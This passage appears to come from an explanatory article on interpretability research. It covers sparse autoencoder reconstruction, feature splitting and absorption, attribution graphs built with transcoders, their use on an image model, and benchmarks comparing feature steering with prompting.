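These scores can make the damage seem smaller than it is. Suppose the original loss is 2 and deleting the activations raises it to 12. A score of 0.982 then means an added loss of 0.18, so the model gives the correct next word about 16 per cent less probability on a typical prediction. At 0.997 the reduction is about 3 per cent. Gemma-2-2B's activations at each word consist of only 2,304 numbers, so a list of 1,000 to 2,000 active features is hardly simpler.

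Sparser descriptions reduce reconstruction quality more. OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through an SAE made the model perform like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't always help. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, with the same number of active features, a dictionary of 65,000 features for attention layers recovered performance less consistently than one of 16,000. Training SAEs on a single domain is more promising. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), such SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose ones and recovered more of the loss.

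### Splitting and absorption

The penalty on active features can itself cause leakage. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with the first letters of words. In some SAEs, two features together detected words starting with L much better than the best single feature did, while one feature was enough for words starting with N. Switching off one of the two L features would leave much of the information about the letter in place.

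*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose the activations for "short" are s + t, where s stands for "starts with S" and t for the word itself. A dictionary containing s and t needs two active features to reconstruct them, while a dictionary containing s and the combined direction s + t needs only one. Both reconstruct "short" perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the second, even though its combined direction mixes two factors.

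The feature for S is then active on most words that start with S but not on "short". Switching it off leaves the information about the first letter of "short" in place, and switching off the feature for "short" removes that information along with the word. Attribution to the S feature also misses "short", although the model still represents the word's first letter.

Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption in *A is for Absorption*. More training data may also increase it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the absorption score rose from 0.10 to 0.21 as the data budget grew from 5 million to 500 million, while loss recovered hardly changed (0.995 and 0.997). A model can therefore perform almost normally on the reconstructed activations even when many features have gaps like the one for "short".

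### Attribution graphs and what they leave out

An SAE describes one point in a network but doesn't show how features at one layer produce features at the next. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, addresses this with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

For one prompt, the method swaps the model's multi-layer perceptrons (the parts that process each word separately) for transcoders and holds the attention weights fixed. Each feature then affects later features linearly, so the method can calculate how much it contributes to each. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through features, to the output. It also has error nodes for the parts of the perceptrons' output that the transcoders don't reproduce.

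The error nodes make the contributions add up exactly, so an exact sum is not evidence that the features explain the behaviour. Without the error nodes, the largest replacement model's most likely next word matched the original model's on only 50 per cent of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps. Because the attention weights are held fixed, a graph also cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

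The arrows in the graph are additive attributions, so checking them requires an intervention. In a companion study, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used those features for that prompt. *circuit-tracer*, a public package, lets other researchers run such tests on open models.

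In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built similar graphs for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one step, not a whole picture. For features in the part of the network that processes the image, earlier features accounted for 46 per cent of the attribution, error nodes for 30 per cent and the model's inputs for 12 per cent. Simplifying the graphs removed the rest. For features in the part that processes the prompt, earlier features accounted for 84 per cent.

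In the graphs, most of the attribution came from the prompt early in generation and from the image later. The researchers then tested this pattern by suppressing the prompt's cat features. Doing so during the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of pictures, but doing so during the last two steps never removed it.

Another test concerned objects that the model tends to draw in red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as a white stop sign. A graph showed that the words "stop sign" increased the activation of a feature for red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed this feature alone or with three others, by multiplying their activations by -80. An annotator who did not know which method had produced each picture labelled 240 pictures per method:

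| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features produced the right colour most often, but their lead over features that are often active together with red was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, and 30 of the 33 they did destroy came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. On the other seven prompts, they destroyed the object about 1 per cent of the time. Redness may be so central to how the model represents a strawberry that the two cannot be separated. The labels cover only the colour and the object, so they don't show how often the background changed.

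### Steering a language model

In language models, prompting has worked better than feature steering. *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Prompting scored highest, and even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

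Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the problem lay mainly in how the features were chosen and labelled. They matched the features of Gemma-2-9B to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, whereas AxBench used labels written by language models. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting remained better. Randomly chosen features with their original labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench, which supports the explanation.

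Both tests take their concepts from feature labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen make theirs easier by keeping only the features that match a label well. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because the labels were simpler. The dictionary may have no good feature for the concept a user wants to steer towards. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.
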